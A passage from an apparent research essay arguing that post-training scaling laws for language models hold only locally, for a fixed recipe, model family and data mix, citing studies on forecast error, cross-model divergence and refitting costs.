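Nobody has tested a post-training forecast across a gap of this size, so how much the gap matters is uncertain. Pretraining gives a rough idea. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted the pass rate of a 12-billion-parameter model from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and even then the typical error levelled off at about 10% of the true value.

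### Laws that hold locally

The evidence best fits a position between the two camps. Post-training follows regular patterns, but each pattern holds for a particular recipe, model family and data mix, and researchers have to refit it when one of these changes. Khatri and colleagues, for example, state their own formula for a "fixed model and training data".

Several kinds of experiment support this reading. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the amount of pretraining changes the slope of the reinforcement learning curve, so two versions of one model can need different coefficients. In RLHF, the gains from extra prompts depend on how well the reward model can score the answers. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other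 got worse. On those tasks, a curve fitted to Qwen's scores would have predicted the wrong direction of change for Gemma.

Different studies find the same curve shapes more often than the same coefficients. Cheng's team showed that straight lines and S-curves are both good local approximations, so finding the same shape in ten studies is weak evidence that the ten runs share a mechanism.

Sceptics can fairly object that a local law is hard to refute, because its defenders can always blame a failed forecast on a change in the recipe or the data and refit the law. The claim becomes testable only if researchers state in advance under which changes the fit should still hold. Lourie's team did something close to this in 2026 by stating that loss can be used to compare models only if the pretraining data is fixed.

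A local law also has to be cheap to refit if it is to save money. Ruan's team found that 12 well-chosen public models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so checking a new prompting method takes only a modest amount of evaluation. Refitting is much less convenient in reinforcement learning. The forecast at 100,000 GPU-hours was fitted to the first 50,000, so repeating it for a new model or dataset would mean completing half of the run first.
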